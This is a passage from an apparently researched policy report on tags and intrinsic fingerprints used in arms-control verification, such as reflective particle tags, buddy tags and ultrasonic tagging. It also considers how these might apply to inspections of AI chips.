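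Detection also does more harm to a smuggler who uses decoys than to a dealer in counterfeit chips. After the recycler in the helicopter case had sold its transistors to the Texas subcontractor, it offered others from the same lot to two more customers. Both turned them down, and a laboratory told the recycler that they were suspected counterfeits. The recycler did not tell the subcontractor, and its first sale stood. Dealers can survive many such rejections, but a single exposed decoy casts doubt on everything in the smuggler's warehouse. Random, thorough checks on a few items therefore deter decoys more strongly than ordinary counterfeits.

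### Which lessons apply to a state

A government trying to hide AI chips from inspectors would have more money and better engineers than a parts dealer, but some of the industry's experience with counterfeits still applies. Printed markings and paperwork are poor evidence, whoever produced them. Inspectors need several different tests and the manufacturer's help to interpret the results. They should also expect the government to adapt to their tests. A Raytheon executive told the Senate committee that by the time the company had worked out how to test for counterfeits, the counterfeiters "have figured out how to get around it".

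Treaty inspectors could not rely on bad workmanship to expose a substitution. Visual inspection caught all 12 of GAO's purchases because the work was poor, but a state laboratory could use clean packages, the right metals and parts from a single batch. The risk scores in AS6171 would also mislead inspectors, because they are based on how much harm a failed component would do, while a treaty inspector cares about how much the owner stands to gain by cheating. An owner may also reasonably refuse to let inspectors dissolve the casing of an expensive chip or examine its design under a microscope.

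Cloning a leading AI accelerator remains hard even for a state, because it requires both the design and a factory advanced enough to make the chip. A decoy, however, doesn't have to match the original's performance. Switching the machine on would have exposed the Super Micro dummies, but a weaker GPU on a convincing board would start. To detect it, an inspector would have to measure its performance or challenge its identity key.

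Genuine chips that no longer work may make the best decoys. A burnt-out H100 has the right die, package and markings, and it would pass every test of authenticity in the table above. As more of these chips wear out, more decoys become available at scrap prices. Inspectors therefore need to account for failed chips as well as working ones, for instance by requiring owners to hand over failed chips or destroy them in front of a witness.

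## Deciding what a tag must prove

Before choosing a tag, a designer has to decide what an inspector should be able to conclude from it. Tolk lists three uses. A tag can show that an item belongs to a permitted group, as a hologram shows that a credit card is a genuine Visa card. It can identify one particular item, so that an inspector knows this is the same seal as last time. And it can help inspectors count things they can't gather in one place, such as missiles that move around the countryside. The tag Sandia developed for mobile missiles had to do all three.

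An owner may accept a tag that proves one thing about an item but object to a tag that proves more. A tag that marks a tank only as permitted reveals little, but one that marks it as permitted tank number 13,647 lets inspectors follow that tank from base to base for years. However, identical tags are harder to protect from copying because, as Fetter and Garwin point out, the owner could destroy a few to learn the secret they all share. If every tag has its own secret, taking one apart doesn't help the owner copy the others.

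### Turning a limit into a ban

Counting is the hardest of the three jobs. Suppose a treaty allows 500 mobile missiles, and inspectors find 60 at one base. The country could keep 60 there whether it had 500 missiles or 600, so the inspectors have learned almost nothing about the total.

More visits don't give inspectors a reliable total. Fetter and Garwin, in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), imagine inspectors who find 30 missiles at site A in January, 40 at site B in June and 50 at site C in December. Adding those figures is meaningless, because the missiles may have moved between visits. Inspecting every site at once would give a true total, but it would take a huge number of inspectors and reveal where every missile was, which would help an enemy plan a first strike.

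Their solution, as with the tanks in Europe, is to turn the limit into a ban on untagged items. The country receives exactly 500 tags, one for each permitted missile. Inspectors then don't need to count every missile, because a single one without a valid tag proves a violation. If the country has 600 missiles and mixes them together at its bases, a random sample of 60 will include about ten untagged ones.

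The chance of detecting a violation also no longer depends on how many missiles the treaty allows. In another of their examples, the owner puts 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area and has a one-in-five chance of spotting each untagged missile in that part. Four inspections a year have an 80 per cent chance of exposing the violation within two years.

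All this assumes the tag is on the right part. A tag on a tank's fender is useless even if nobody can peel it off, because the owner can unbolt the fender and attach it to one tank after another to get them past the inspectors. Fetter and Garwin recommend tagging the turret, which is expensive and hard to remove. In an AI server, the equivalent part is the GPU.

Tags can't make up for a vague treaty either. If inspectors find an armed man in uniform without a tag, his government can say he is a policeman, not a soldier. A limit on "advanced chips" would need a definition precise enough to rule out that kind of answer.

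### Items that inspectors never see

An untagged missile proves a violation only if somebody sees it. A country could keep 500 tagged missiles at its bases and another 100 untagged ones in a warehouse that no inspector visits, and checking the tags would not reveal the extra missiles.

Fetter and Garwin accept this, but argue that tags make the hidden missiles much less useful. If inspectors check tags at every known factory, repair shop and test range, the owner has to build secret facilities of each kind for the hidden missiles. That costs money and lets more people in on the secret, and a single train crash could expose it. They also concede that a limit helps a cheat in a way that a complete ban would not, because crews can train openly on the legal missiles and then operate the hidden ones.

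The argument only partly applies to AI chips. A missile is a threat even in a warehouse, but GPUs need power and cooling to run, so a large secret stock is hard to use without being noticed. But GPUs don't need test flights, and technicians trained on declared machines could run hidden ones just as well.

Treating an untagged missile as proof of a violation also creates a political difficulty. An owner with something to hide will delay or refuse an inspection rather than let anyone find such a missile, and other governments may then accept no weaker evidence. Fetter and Garwin expect that inspectors would usually have to act on weaker evidence, such as refusals, damaged tags or missiles leaving a base in a hurry. They count it as a success that tags provoke such behaviour. That is fair only if the treaty's members have agreed beforehand how to respond to a refusal.

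### What START tested and what it used

The United States spent years developing secure tags for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), its agreement with the Soviet Union to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Fuller, who managed the Department of Energy's part of the work from 1990 to 1992, describes the effort in *US START TID Development Program* (2006).

Sandia began in the mid-1980s with the reflective particle tag, a patch of clear plastic containing flakes that glint in a random pattern. In about 1988 or 1989, Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, quietly defeated the first version for the US military's Joint Staff. The embarrassment probably helped bring in more money. The government spent about $30 million over six years, and when one laboratory developed a tag, another tried to defeat it.

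American negotiators demonstrated the particle tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989, according to *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994), the report of a test programme for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. Neither this tag nor any of its rivals was ready for production yet, so the agency hired a contractor, BDM, to test and develop them, at first for $3.9 million and later for up to $11 million.

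Several of the tags gave inconsistent readings. One system used ultrasound to read the internal structure of a missile's casing. It was very unlikely to confuse two casings, but it too often rejected the right one, especially if the scanner was slightly out of position. Another tag, made of diodes, gave different readings as the temperature changed. Under a treaty, a false rejection amounts to accusing the owner of cheating. Fetter and Garwin warn that an owner might cause false alarms deliberately, so that inspectors would be used to them when the real cheating began.

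The particle tag got furthest in development. BDM's programme produced ten sets of reading equipment, which the agency put into storage. Hill and colleagues describe the sets as fully functional and, with minor changes to eight, suitable for field use.

The START Treaty, which the two presidents signed on 31 July 1991, used none of this equipment. Each mobile long-range missile instead had a "unique identifier", a non-repeating number that the owner supplied and applied. Inspectors could read it only from agreed places on the missile's launch canister or first stage, depending on the missile. The US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol START Treaty* specifies these places.

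New START, the successor treaty, extended the numbers to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that each side could deploy up to 700 of these, carrying up to 1,550 warheads. A five-year extension kept the treaty in force until February 2026. Even plain numbers caused practical trouble. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on the Replication of Unique Identifiers* (2013) records American and Russian officials discussing how to repeat a missile's number on the submarine launcher that held it.

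The owner could still use a number twice, but inspectors can compare the numbers they see with the owner's declared list and ask about any that are not on it or are in the wrong place.

### Why the secure tags lost

Fuller did not know the government's final strategy and offers only possible reasons. One or both countries may have found the tags too complicated or too intrusive, or Washington may have made the decision out of political expediency.

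The particle tag worked, so technical failure doesn't explain why it was rejected. It may explain why the ultrasonic tag was dropped. Fuller recalls that the Pentagon prepared both for deployment, but Hill and colleagues report that the ultrasonic system's developers recommended shelving it after laboratory tests. Cost is an unlikely reason for rejecting the tags. Fetter and Garwin calculated that even at $15,000 a tag, marking all 142,200 weapons that NATO proposed to allow in Europe would cost about $2 billion, a small fraction of what the armies spent each year.

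Intrusion is the most convincing explanation. The laboratories approved only tags that nobody could remove without damaging the missile. That reassures an inspector, but the owner must accept a foreign government's device permanently attached to a nuclear weapon. The Americans would presumably have had to accept the same on their own missiles. BDM reached a similar view of tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in 1991. It called tagging large numbers of them in operational units "impractical and probably non-negotiable" and recommended serial numbers for tracking the destruction of most types.

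### A tag that stays beside the item

Sandia also worked on a tag that never touches the weapon. In *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (1991), Jordan lists the objections to attached tags that this design was meant to address. Owners worried that an attached tag might interfere with a missile or help an enemy target it. Inspectors would need direct access to missiles in silos and sealed canisters, and if they kept seeing the same numbered missile at a repair depot, they would learn how unreliable it was.

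The buddy tag is a box, originally about the size of a briefcase, that works like this:

1. The inspecting side issues one tag for each item that the treaty allows. The owner keeps the tags at the same sites as the items, in a shielded storeroom if it prefers.
2. The inspectors name a site at short notice. From that moment, the owner may not move any items or tags in or out.
3. A motion sensor and a clock in each tag record any movement while the inspectors travel.
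4. The inspectors count the items and the tags. They also check that each tag is genuine, that nobody has opened it and that it has stayed still.

If there are more items than tags, the owner has broken the limit. Without the motion sensor, the owner could make up the shortage by rushing in tags from another site.

Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, apply tagging to a country that declares 50 warheads at two sites but has 60. It has only 50 tags, so at least one site must have too few. If the country leaves the whole shortage at one site, inspectors who choose a site at random have an even chance of detecting the violation on the first visit. Tags also help an honest country if inspectors find warheads at an unexpected third site, perhaps for maintenance, because they show that the warheads are part of the permitted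 stock.

Jordan's sensor could detect an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity. It could distinguish that from the shaking caused by a 27-tonne lorry crossing a speed bump just over a metre away, or a locomotive passing within four metres. Jordan judged that no country could move a tag more gently than that. This is a judgement about engineering, and the sensor works because no real vehicle rides so smoothly. Physics alone would allow a tag to speed up at that rate for 12 hours and slow down for another 12, travelling about 180 kilometres.

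DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) describe a prototype tag from Sandia and Princeton University. They required it to raise an alarm if it moved more than a metre and to ignore movements under 75 centimetres, distances they admit were arbitrary. The tag was meant to last ten years, but the prototype's batteries lasted little more than a day. Jordan, who reviewed the work, suggested that the owner switch the tags on only when an inspection is called. The treaty would then need a deadline for switching them on that was too short for anyone to fetch tags from elsewhere.

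The motion sensor alone cost $8,600. Another suggestion was a satellite-navigation receiver, which costs less than $20 and is accurate to a few metres. It could easily show that a tag had not come from a site many kilometres away, but it would have trouble picking up a signal in a bunker, and an attacker can fake satellite signals.

The project was small. Glaser (2021), in review slides with the same title, gives its budget as $150,000 and describes only initial tests against industrial noise. Those tests had not established the smallest movement the tag could detect. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* (2020) reports that the team later built a version around a low-noise sensor free of export controls and tested it indoors and outdoors.

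The buddy tag's main weakness is that the owner can replace the real items with mock-ups, and better sensors would not fix this. Inspectors see the items but don't touch them, and nothing connects a particular tag to a particular item. The alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case could have put a genuine buddy tag beside every dummy server. DeLand and colleagues reply that the diverted warheads would then have no tags and would need a secret support system of their own. They also propose seals on the containers, or measurements on a random sample to confirm that the warheads are real. These measures would help, but they would bring back some of the intrusion the buddy tag was designed to avoid.

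A system that relies on buddy tags also needs a way to watch the site's exits between the announcement and the inspection. Satellites may be able to do this for missiles, but warheads and GPUs are much smaller.

### What a designer should write down

According to Fuller, the START laboratories began work "without much, if any, formal criteria", and their requirements kept changing. BDM gathered the requirements into a single document only in October 1990, nine months before START was signed. A designer can avoid some of this trouble by settling four questions before looking at any technology.

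What a tag must prove depends partly on how much the adversary would spend. Tolk separates the cost of developing a way to copy a tag from the cost of each copy, and thinks an adversary might pay several million dollars per tag in some cases. The START designers assumed an unlimited budget. With AI chips, the number of items matters as much as their value, because an attacker who spends $10 million on a copying method and uses it on 10,000 chips pays only $1,000 per chip in development costs.

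The designer also needs to know how long the adversary will be alone with the item. Tolk recommends a fairly simple tag for items under constant, reliable supervision. The tag must be much stronger if the owner has years of private access. It helps if inspectors can remove a few tags at random and take them to a laboratory, because a forger can't be sure which features the laboratory will examine.

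The choice of tag also depends on how much intrusion the owner will tolerate, including who attaches the tag, what they may touch, whether the item has to stop working and what each reading reveals. Fetter and Garwin suggest supplying twice as many tags as needed and letting the owner choose half at random to take apart, to confirm that they contain no transmitters or cameras. This also shows the owner how the tags work, so it suits tags that remain hard to copy even when their design is public.

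Finally, the designer has to decide how long the tag must last and in what conditions. Batteries run down and glue ages, while forgers get better equipment, so Fetter and Garwin propose periodically replacing tags with ones that use different protection. Durability requirements can also be too strict. BDM based its first environmental standard on a rail-based missile programme, then recommended relaxing the harshest parts because they might have ruled out ordinary commercial components before anyone knew where the tags would be used. A tag for a chip that spends a few years in an air-conditioned hall doesn't need to survive a winter on a missile launcher, but it does have to withstand the chip's heat.

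## Making and reading reflective particle tags

Don Bauder, who started Sandia's work on particle tags, summed up the problem of forgery in four principles, which Tolk reports:

1. A forger with the same technology can duplicate any pattern that follows a design. Counterfeiters in Hong Kong had recently done this with the holograms on credit cards.
2. A forger can duplicate any surface feature. There is a limit to how fine the copy can be, but it lies beyond any magnification that inspectors can practically use in the field.
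3. A forger can duplicate any flat pattern, however complicated.
4. The hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one that a random process has produced.

The reflective particle tag combines randomness with depth, which makes it hard to copy. A hologram changes as the viewer moves, unlike a flat pattern, but a factory stamps every copy from one master, and a second factory can do the same. Ink spattered on paper is random but flat, so a good scanner and printer can reproduce it. Even Sandia can't make the same particle tag twice. This matters under a treaty because the owner of a tagged item will probably know exactly how to make the tags.

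The fourth principle only ranks patterns by difficulty. It doesn't promise that any of them is impossible to copy.

### Flakes, resin and marks

The tag is a patch of clear resin, about 15 millimetres square in recent versions, filled with flakes of micaceous hematite, an iron ore that breaks into thin, shiny plates. Tolk explains that Sandia chose it mainly because the crushed flakes have irregular shapes, so an inspector can also check each flake's outline and a forger must also reproduce it. Flakes of aluminium-coated plastic film would be enough against a less determined adversary.

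Merkle, Horak and colleagues report in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* that the original recipe was 28 parts resin to 72 parts hematite flakes by weight. Hematite is so dense that the resin still fills more than half the volume. When the team needed more flakes in about 2010, it obtained ore from the same deposit and matched the original sizes and shine. The new flakes averaged 0.18 millimetres across, but their sizes varied widely. To apply a tag, an inspector cleans and marks a small area, daubs on the mixture and hardens it under an ultraviolet lamp, which takes a few minutes.

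Tolk calls the adhesive one of the hardest ingredients to choose. It has to be thick enough to keep the flakes suspended while wet, and stable enough afterwards to stop them shifting. It also has to stick to the item more strongly than it sticks to itself, so that trying to peel off the tag breaks it into small pieces. The adhesive both holds the pattern and attaches it to the item, so there is no separate label to lift.

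Merkle and colleagues tested how a newer version, made with a two-part epoxy, would fail. They glued samples to several materials and pulled until something gave way. The tag material typically broke before its bond with the surface did, which is the desired result. The exception was painted steel at −50°C, where the paint came off the steel. Bare metal is a better place for a tag, because a tag on a painted item can come off with the paint.

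The tag also carries alignment marks, which show the inspector where to place the reader. These must not fade or move, and must be easy for the operator to find. Merkle and colleagues planned to put the marks among the flakes in field versions, for security. An optional clear overcoat keeps out moisture, protects against scratches and, if the inspector applies it properly, makes copying and transfer harder.

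### Why the light has to move

Each flake acts as a tiny mirror. Under a single lamp, the camera records bright spots only from flakes angled to reflect the light into the lens. If a flake tilts by one degree, its reflection swings by two degrees, which moves the reflected light about 3.5 millimetres at a distance of ten centimetres. When the inspector switches to a lamp in another position, a different set of flakes lights up.

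Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, measured how different these patterns are. They compared images of the same tag under different lamps, and images of different tags. They could not statistically distinguish the two sets of comparison scores, so moving the light by 90 degrees changed the image as much as replacing the tag.

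A flat photograph fails as a forgery because its printed spots stay in the same places whichever lamp is on. If it matches the stored image under one lamp, it won't match under the next. A forger would have to put thousands of flakes in the right places and tilt each one correctly.

Each lamp position adds another set of flakes that the forger has to get right. The reader that BDM tested for the Pentagon around 1990 used 20 positions, according to Hill and colleagues. Later readers used far fewer. The 2010 prototype had two, which Merkle and colleagues chose for simplicity, intending to use more in the field.

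### From picture to score

Sandia's first readers included instant-print and 35-millimetre film cameras. The prints look like a starry sky, and Tolk found that experienced operators could match them very reliably by picking out "constellations". But the operators couldn't always tell when a constellation had moved slightly, which is the kind of difference a careful counterfeit would show. The 35-millimetre camera recorded more detail, but its film needed developing, and by then the owner could have moved or replaced a suspect item. For treaty work, Sandia built a system with a video camera and a computer that could compare the images on the spot. A reading goes like this:

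1. The inspector uses the marks to place the reader within about a millimetre of its position at the first reading. If it is much further off, the pattern of reflections changes significantly.
2. The reader takes an image under each lamp in turn.
3. The computer removes the background from each image, leaving only the reflections.
4. It shifts the new image to line up with the stored one.
5. It compares the two mathematically, then repeats the last two steps until the result stops improving.

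The comparison can use correlation, a standard measure of how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, or pixel-by-pixel subtraction, which leaves almost nothing if the images match. Sandia chose subtraction because it was slightly easier to program.

A strip of six pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 9, can show how image subtraction works. One way to score the difference between two images is to square the difference in brightness at each pixel, add the squares, and divide by the total of the squared brightnesses in both images. Identical images score 0 per cent, and images with no bright pixels in common score 100 per cent.

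| Image | Brightness of the six pixels | Difference from first reading |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 9, 0, 0, 7, 0, 4 | |
| Same tag, later | 8, 0, 1, 7, 0, 4 | 0.7% |
| Same later image, one pixel to the right | 0, 8, 0, 1, 7, 0 | 95% |
| Different tag | 0, 8, 0, 0, 6, 5 | 85% |

The later reading of the same tag differs by 1 at two pixels, so the squared differences add up to 2. The squared brightnesses add up to 146 in the first image and 130 in the second, and dividing 2 by their total, 276, gives 0.7 per cent. Shifting the later image by one pixel makes the genuine tag match less well than the wrong one, so the computer has to line up the images before comparing them. Real images have a million pixels or more.

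The designer then sets a pass mark. For BDM's Universal Reader, a later system based on a Sandia design, Hill and colleagues describe thresholds that keep the chance of either a false acceptance or a false rejection below one in a million. These figures cover accidental confusion between tags and don't measure how well a deliberate copy would do.

Even when a tag scores well, Tolk recommends examining it with a small hand-held microscope to check that the reflections come from flakes of the right material, that the tag appears to have been through the proper manufacturing process, and that nobody has cut or lifted it.

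### The 1990s system and its rebuild

BDM ran operational tests of the particle tag in November 1990 and April 1992. Between the two tests, Sandia changed the resin. The new version was simpler to apply, hardened faster and gave brighter reflections. Hill and colleagues also call it "less susceptible to tampering". Sandia's portable video reader worked reliably from about −29°C to 52°C.

BDM also tested adhesive security tape with a disc of hematite flakes added. Later readings tended to match the first image less well if that image was taken before the tape was applied. Cold and a low density of flakes made the mismatch worse. Applying the tape apparently disturbed the pattern slightly, so an inspector should take the reference image only once the tag is in place.

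By 2009, Sandia was rebuilding the system with modern cameras and software. Gonzales and colleagues used a method other researchers had developed for recognising the same object in different photographs. The software finds distinctive patches in each image, more than 12,000 in one example. It describes each patch with 128 numbers that don't depend on its size or rotation, then pairs up patches that look alike. Next, it picks three pairs at random and calculates the shift, rotation and change of scale that would align the two images. It counts how many of the remaining pairs then line up to within one pixel, repeats this with other sets of three, and keeps the best result. The score is the percentage of patches in the new image that line up.

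The team had 4,932 images of 244 tags, taken under four lamps. It compared one image of each tag with the whole collection, making about 1.2 million comparisons. In 1,005 of these, both images showed the same tag under the same lamp. These matching pairs scored 45 per cent on average, and the lowest score, from an image with focus problems, was 3.3 per cent. The non-matching pairs averaged 0.02 per cent and never scored above 0.46 per cent. Any pass mark between 0.46 and 3.3 per cent would have sorted every pair correctly.

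A second check rejected any match that needed a large shift, a rotation of two degrees or more, or a scale change of 2 per cent or more. The marks should already have positioned the reader almost correctly, so a true match needs only a small correction. All the correct pairs passed and all the wrong ones failed.

That is an excellent result for telling genuine tags apart, but none of the wrong pairs included a forgery. The pass mark is also so low that a tag could pass after somebody replaced nine-tenths of it, because the surviving tenth could still score roughly 4.5 per cent. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't detect small altered areas, and they planned to add pixel subtraction to find them. Until then, a match would show that the tag was probably the right one, but it wouldn't rule out tampering.

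In 2010, Merkle and colleagues tested a complete prototype in which a laptop controlled the lamps and camera and looked up the stored images. They ran 1,543 trials on three tags, removing and repositioning the reader each time. The system confirmed the tag in 86 per cent of trials. The other 14 per cent, about 216 trials, all failed because of the equipment. In nearly three-quarters of these failures, the software could not read the printed label that identified which stored image to use, so the team recommended a barcode.

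The main worry had been that the operator would misalign the reader, but this caused none of the failed trials. The prototype was easy to align but unreliable at reading its own labels. Both findings concern convenience more than security, and the team reports no trials with a wrong or altered tag. Three tags are also a small sample.

### Reading a tag without touching it

The 2010 reader had to touch the tag or dock with a flat frame around it. Some owners won't let an inspector's equipment touch a sensitive item, and a flat frame doesn't fit a curved surface, such as the end of a uranium cylinder. In *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags* (2013), Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues proposed a non-contact reader that would take 126 images in about a second, using six lamp positions, three colours of light and seven focal depths.

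*Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes a reader made of a ring with handles, a camera and three lamps. The inspector holds it about 10 centimetres above the tag. A screen shows two sets of crosshairs, one for the camera and one for the tag, and a marker like the bubble in a spirit level. When the inspector lines these up closely enough, the reader automatically takes about 100 pictures in just over a second, and the software keeps the sharpest four for each lamp.

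Nobody can hold a camera perfectly still, so the handheld reader has to accept light from flakes at a wider range of angles. It registers flakes tilted within 6 degrees of the ideal, compared with about 1.7 degrees for the older reader. This makes each flake's tilt less informative, and a forger would not need to place flakes as precisely.

The team estimated whether other changes made up for the loss. The number of flakes visible in each image grows with the square of the angle allowed, so it rose by a factor of (6/1.7)<sup>2</sup>, or about 12. They assumed that this gain cancelled the loss in precision. The sharper camera could also distinguish 25 points around the edge of a typical flake, up from 16, and locate the flake's centre to within 3.4 thousandths of a millimetre, down from 6.7. Multiplying 25/16 by 6.7/3.4 gives about 3, so they rated the new reader about three times as secure.

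Smartt and colleagues call this estimate very rough and say that no method exists for measuring a tag's security in absolute terms. The estimate measures how much detail the images contain. Tags may not become harder to forge in proportion to that detail, particularly if the software doesn't use all of it.

Their test was small as well. They compared 24 images of two tags with stored images of the same tags, using an arbitrary pass mark of 5 per cent. The scores ranged from 7.9 to 35.6 per cent, so every image passed, some narrowly. Five comparisons with the wrong tag gave scores of practically zero. The test showed that a person can hold the reader steadily enough for it to work, but two tags are far too few to establish how often it would make mistakes.

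Sandia continued to develop the idea. A US patent, *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags* (2020), covers a reader that measures its own alignment and takes a burst of images when the alignment is good enough.

### Heat, age and access

Tolk says the technology's main drawbacks are that it needs a reader and stored images. For less demanding uses, Tolk prefers holograms or other tags that inspectors can check by eye. The stored images also need the same protection from tampering as any other registry.

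Heat could be a problem on AI hardware. Merkle and colleagues found that the original resin starts to turn soft and rubbery at 50°C, its glass transition temperature, and a busy GPU commonly runs hotter than that. The resin decomposes only above 400°C, but repeated softening might let the flakes move and cause false rejections. The team tested the tags' strength by pulling them off microchips and circuit boards at up to 71°C, but this didn't show whether the pattern stayed the same. Somebody would need to run tagged boards for months and read the tags repeatedly before relying on this resin in a data centre.

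Sandia's papers describe the tag as stable through years of use, but Gonzales, Merkle, Smartt and their colleagues did not test tags for that long. A technician may also scratch a tag by accident, and in 2010 Merkle and colleagues were still developing software to distinguish a scratch or dent from a deliberate cut. If the software is too strict, the inspector accuses honest owners, and if it is too lenient, an attacker can hide an alteration among the scratches.

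The inspector also has to reach the tag. Even the handheld reader needs a clear view from 10 centimetres, and a GPU board usually sits under a large cooler inside a closed server. The tag has to be on the board itself to identify the right part, so staff might have to shut down the server and slide it out for every reading. That is tolerable for a random sample once or twice a year, but probably not for thousands of machines every month.

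### Sandia's confidence and Johnston's doubts

Tolk wrote in 1992 that reflective particle tags were the most secure tags then available, and that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed one. Two decades later, Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues wrote in *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader* that the tag "has proven resistant to duplication, counterfeiting, and removal without detection".

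Roger Johnston, who led teams that attacked seals at Los Alamos and later Argonne National Laboratory, distrusts claims like these. In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, a Los Alamos team reported fooling the checks on all 79 unpowered seals it examined, using quick, low-tech methods. More expensive seals were not reliably better. In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) adds that sophisticated technology doesn't automatically improve security.

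Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, list tags among the technologies at great risk of becoming "security theater", measures that look protective but do little to hinder a real adversary. They give 25 warning signs and judge that 16 often apply to nuclear seals. Several of the signs also fit the particle tag. Its developers were very confident, had already spent a lot of money and published most of the test results themselves. Johnston and Garcia warn that people who test their own products typically find few weaknesses.

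But other signs don't fit. Johnston and Warner worry about devices that no hostile expert has examined, whereas Livermore attacked the first particle tag and defeated it. They also worry about designs with no particular adversary in mind, but the START laboratories assumed an adversary with an unlimited budget. The list reflects the two men's experience and has not been tested as a method of prediction. They concede that some signs also apply to highly effective security.

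Fuller's 2006 letter to *Physics and Society* replies to a different article but also answers much of Johnston's criticism. Fuller agrees that most tags and seals are too easy to counterfeit or move, but the hematite tag and the ultrasonic tag were the only two unpowered methods that passed the American technical review for strategic weapons. In Fuller's view, powered tags with cryptographic keys resist tampering better, but their batteries need attention every two or three years, which gives the owner an excuse to handle them. Fuller had helped run the START tag programme, so the account is informed but not independent.

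Some outside testing followed Livermore's success. BDM designed a loop seal with its ends embedded in a clear block of epoxy and hematite flakes. The Idaho laboratory attacked the seal but had not opened it undetected by the time Hill and colleagues wrote their report. They also report that Idaho assessed the Universal Reader system. This is hard to reconcile with Jones's account that Idaho never specifically assessed readers, unless the work covered only other parts of the system.

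Johnston's results from seals don't show that anyone can copy a particle tag. Defeating a seal usually means opening and closing it without leaving a trace, while copying this tag means reproducing the positions and tilts of thousands of flakes. There is good physical reason to believe this is very hard, and no successful copy of the improved tag has been publicly reported. Johnston's criticism applies more strongly to the rest of the system. Johnston and Garcia argue that a tag is no better than the procedures for storing, fitting and reading it, and the training of the people who carry them out. For example, an inspector who skips the microscope may miss signs of tampering that the matching software wasn't designed to detect.

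The tag has also changed since the attacks of the early 1990s. Merkle and colleagues accept that the epoxy version would need a new vulnerability assessment, and the same reasoning applies to the handheld reader and the newer software. Johnston and Garcia say that a thorough assessment needs dozens or hundreds of samples, some of which the attackers will destroy. They recommend publishing a summary that omits sensitive details but states who carried out the attacks, whether they had a conflict of interest, how many attacks they tried, and how much time and money each took. A government that wanted other countries to trust the current tag could start by commissioning such an assessment from a laboratory that had no part in designing it.

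## Using an item's own surface or structure as its fingerprint

An inspector who uses a reflective particle tag has to trust the resin that bonds it to the item. An intrinsic fingerprint, such as the grain of the item's metal or the scratches left by a machine tool, is part of the item, so an attacker has to move the material itself to move the fingerprint. Palm and De Volpi conclude in *Plastic-Casting Intrinsic-Surface Unique Identifier* that this makes an intrinsic tag much harder to transfer than an attached one.

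As with a tag on a tank's fender, the fingerprint identifies only the part it belongs to, so the inspector has to choose a part that is hard to swap. The inspector also has to use a feature the item already has, and that feature must survive years of heat, corrosion and handling, be within reach of a reading device, and be one the owner will let a foreign inspector measure. If a technician ruins the fingerprint, the inspector cannot replace it like an applied tag, and has to enrol a different patch of the item after first getting some other proof that it is still the same item.

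### Plastic casts of a metal surface

The Western European Union, a defence alliance, first proposed identifying treaty items by their surface roughness, according to Palm and DeVolpi (1991), in *Intrinsic-Surface-Tag Image Authentication*. At Argonne National Laboratory, they developed a version that works much like taking a fingerprint:

1. The inspector chooses an area about a centimetre square and usually roughens it with sandpaper to add detail.
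2. The inspector dips a strip of plastic tape in acetone, which softens it, and lays it on the area. The plastic flows into grooves less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide, then hardens.
3. The inspector throws away the first cast, which picks up loose debris, and makes another as the reference. A bar-code label then covers the area to protect it.
4. A laboratory photographs the cast under an electron microscope. After each later inspection, it compares images of the new cast with the stored ones.

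Palm and De Volpi describe the reader as "a human with a container of solvent and a strip of casting tape", so an owner who worries about electronics near a weapon may find this method easy to accept.

The laboratory work is slow, however. At a magnification of 5,000, each image covers about five millionths of the tagged area, and the operator has to find the same spot on every cast. Two full-time workers could check about two casts a week. Palm and De Volpi proposed an automated system that could check 30 a week, but even that would need more than 60 years to get through 100,000 chips, so inspectors could check only a sample. They would also learn the result days after leaving the site, so the owner would have even more time to replace a suspect item than with Sandia's film cameras.

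### Echoes from inside the material

An ultrasonic reader sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the item and records the echoes from grains, fibres and other irregularities below the surface, where scratches and corrosion should matter less. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed the method as the ultrasonic tag of the START programme and later adapted it to metal. The method can also identify seals. Hill and colleagues describe a plan to put seals with ultrasonic signatures on the lids of pits used for casting rocket motors.

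*Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (Good, Simpkins and colleagues, 2003) describes a trial of the method on five dummy B61 nuclear bombs containing no explosives or nuclear material. The researchers took two reference readings of each bomb. Then someone covered the label on one bomb, and the operator had to identify it from its echoes. The computer scored each comparison on a scale where 0 meant a perfect match and about 1 meant unrelated items. The pass mark was 0.6.

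In the first test, the operator took two new readings and compared each with all ten on file. Four of these 20 comparisons should have matched, but two of the four failed, with scores of 0.62 and 0.70. The operator still identified the right bomb, perhaps helped by knowing roughly where it stood in the row. Before the second test, staff moved a bomb out of sight of the others. The operator took one reading, and all ten comparisons were correct.

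A pass mark of 0.75 would have removed the two errors, but a good pass mark is easy to find after seeing the scores. Two unknown bombs are too few to establish an error rate. Good and colleagues were more concerned that repeat readings of the same bomb typically differed by 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.1 normally for their equipment. They could not explain the larger differences.

The reader also had to return to within half a millimetre of the same place, so the team built a frame that fitted against the bomb's lifting lugs. The frame did not fit a sixth bomb, which was a different model, because of an irregularity in the surface. The reader needed a water-based gel between it and the bomb, but Good and colleagues wanted a fluid that would be safer around real weapons. The method still needed a nuclear safety study before anyone could use it on one.

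More recent equipment is easier to handle. In *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification* (2016), Good, Tanner and colleagues used a handheld probe that had no moving parts and took a reading in less than a second. They correctly sorted five stainless steel specimens with it, but this is another very small sample.

### Laser scans of nuclear containers

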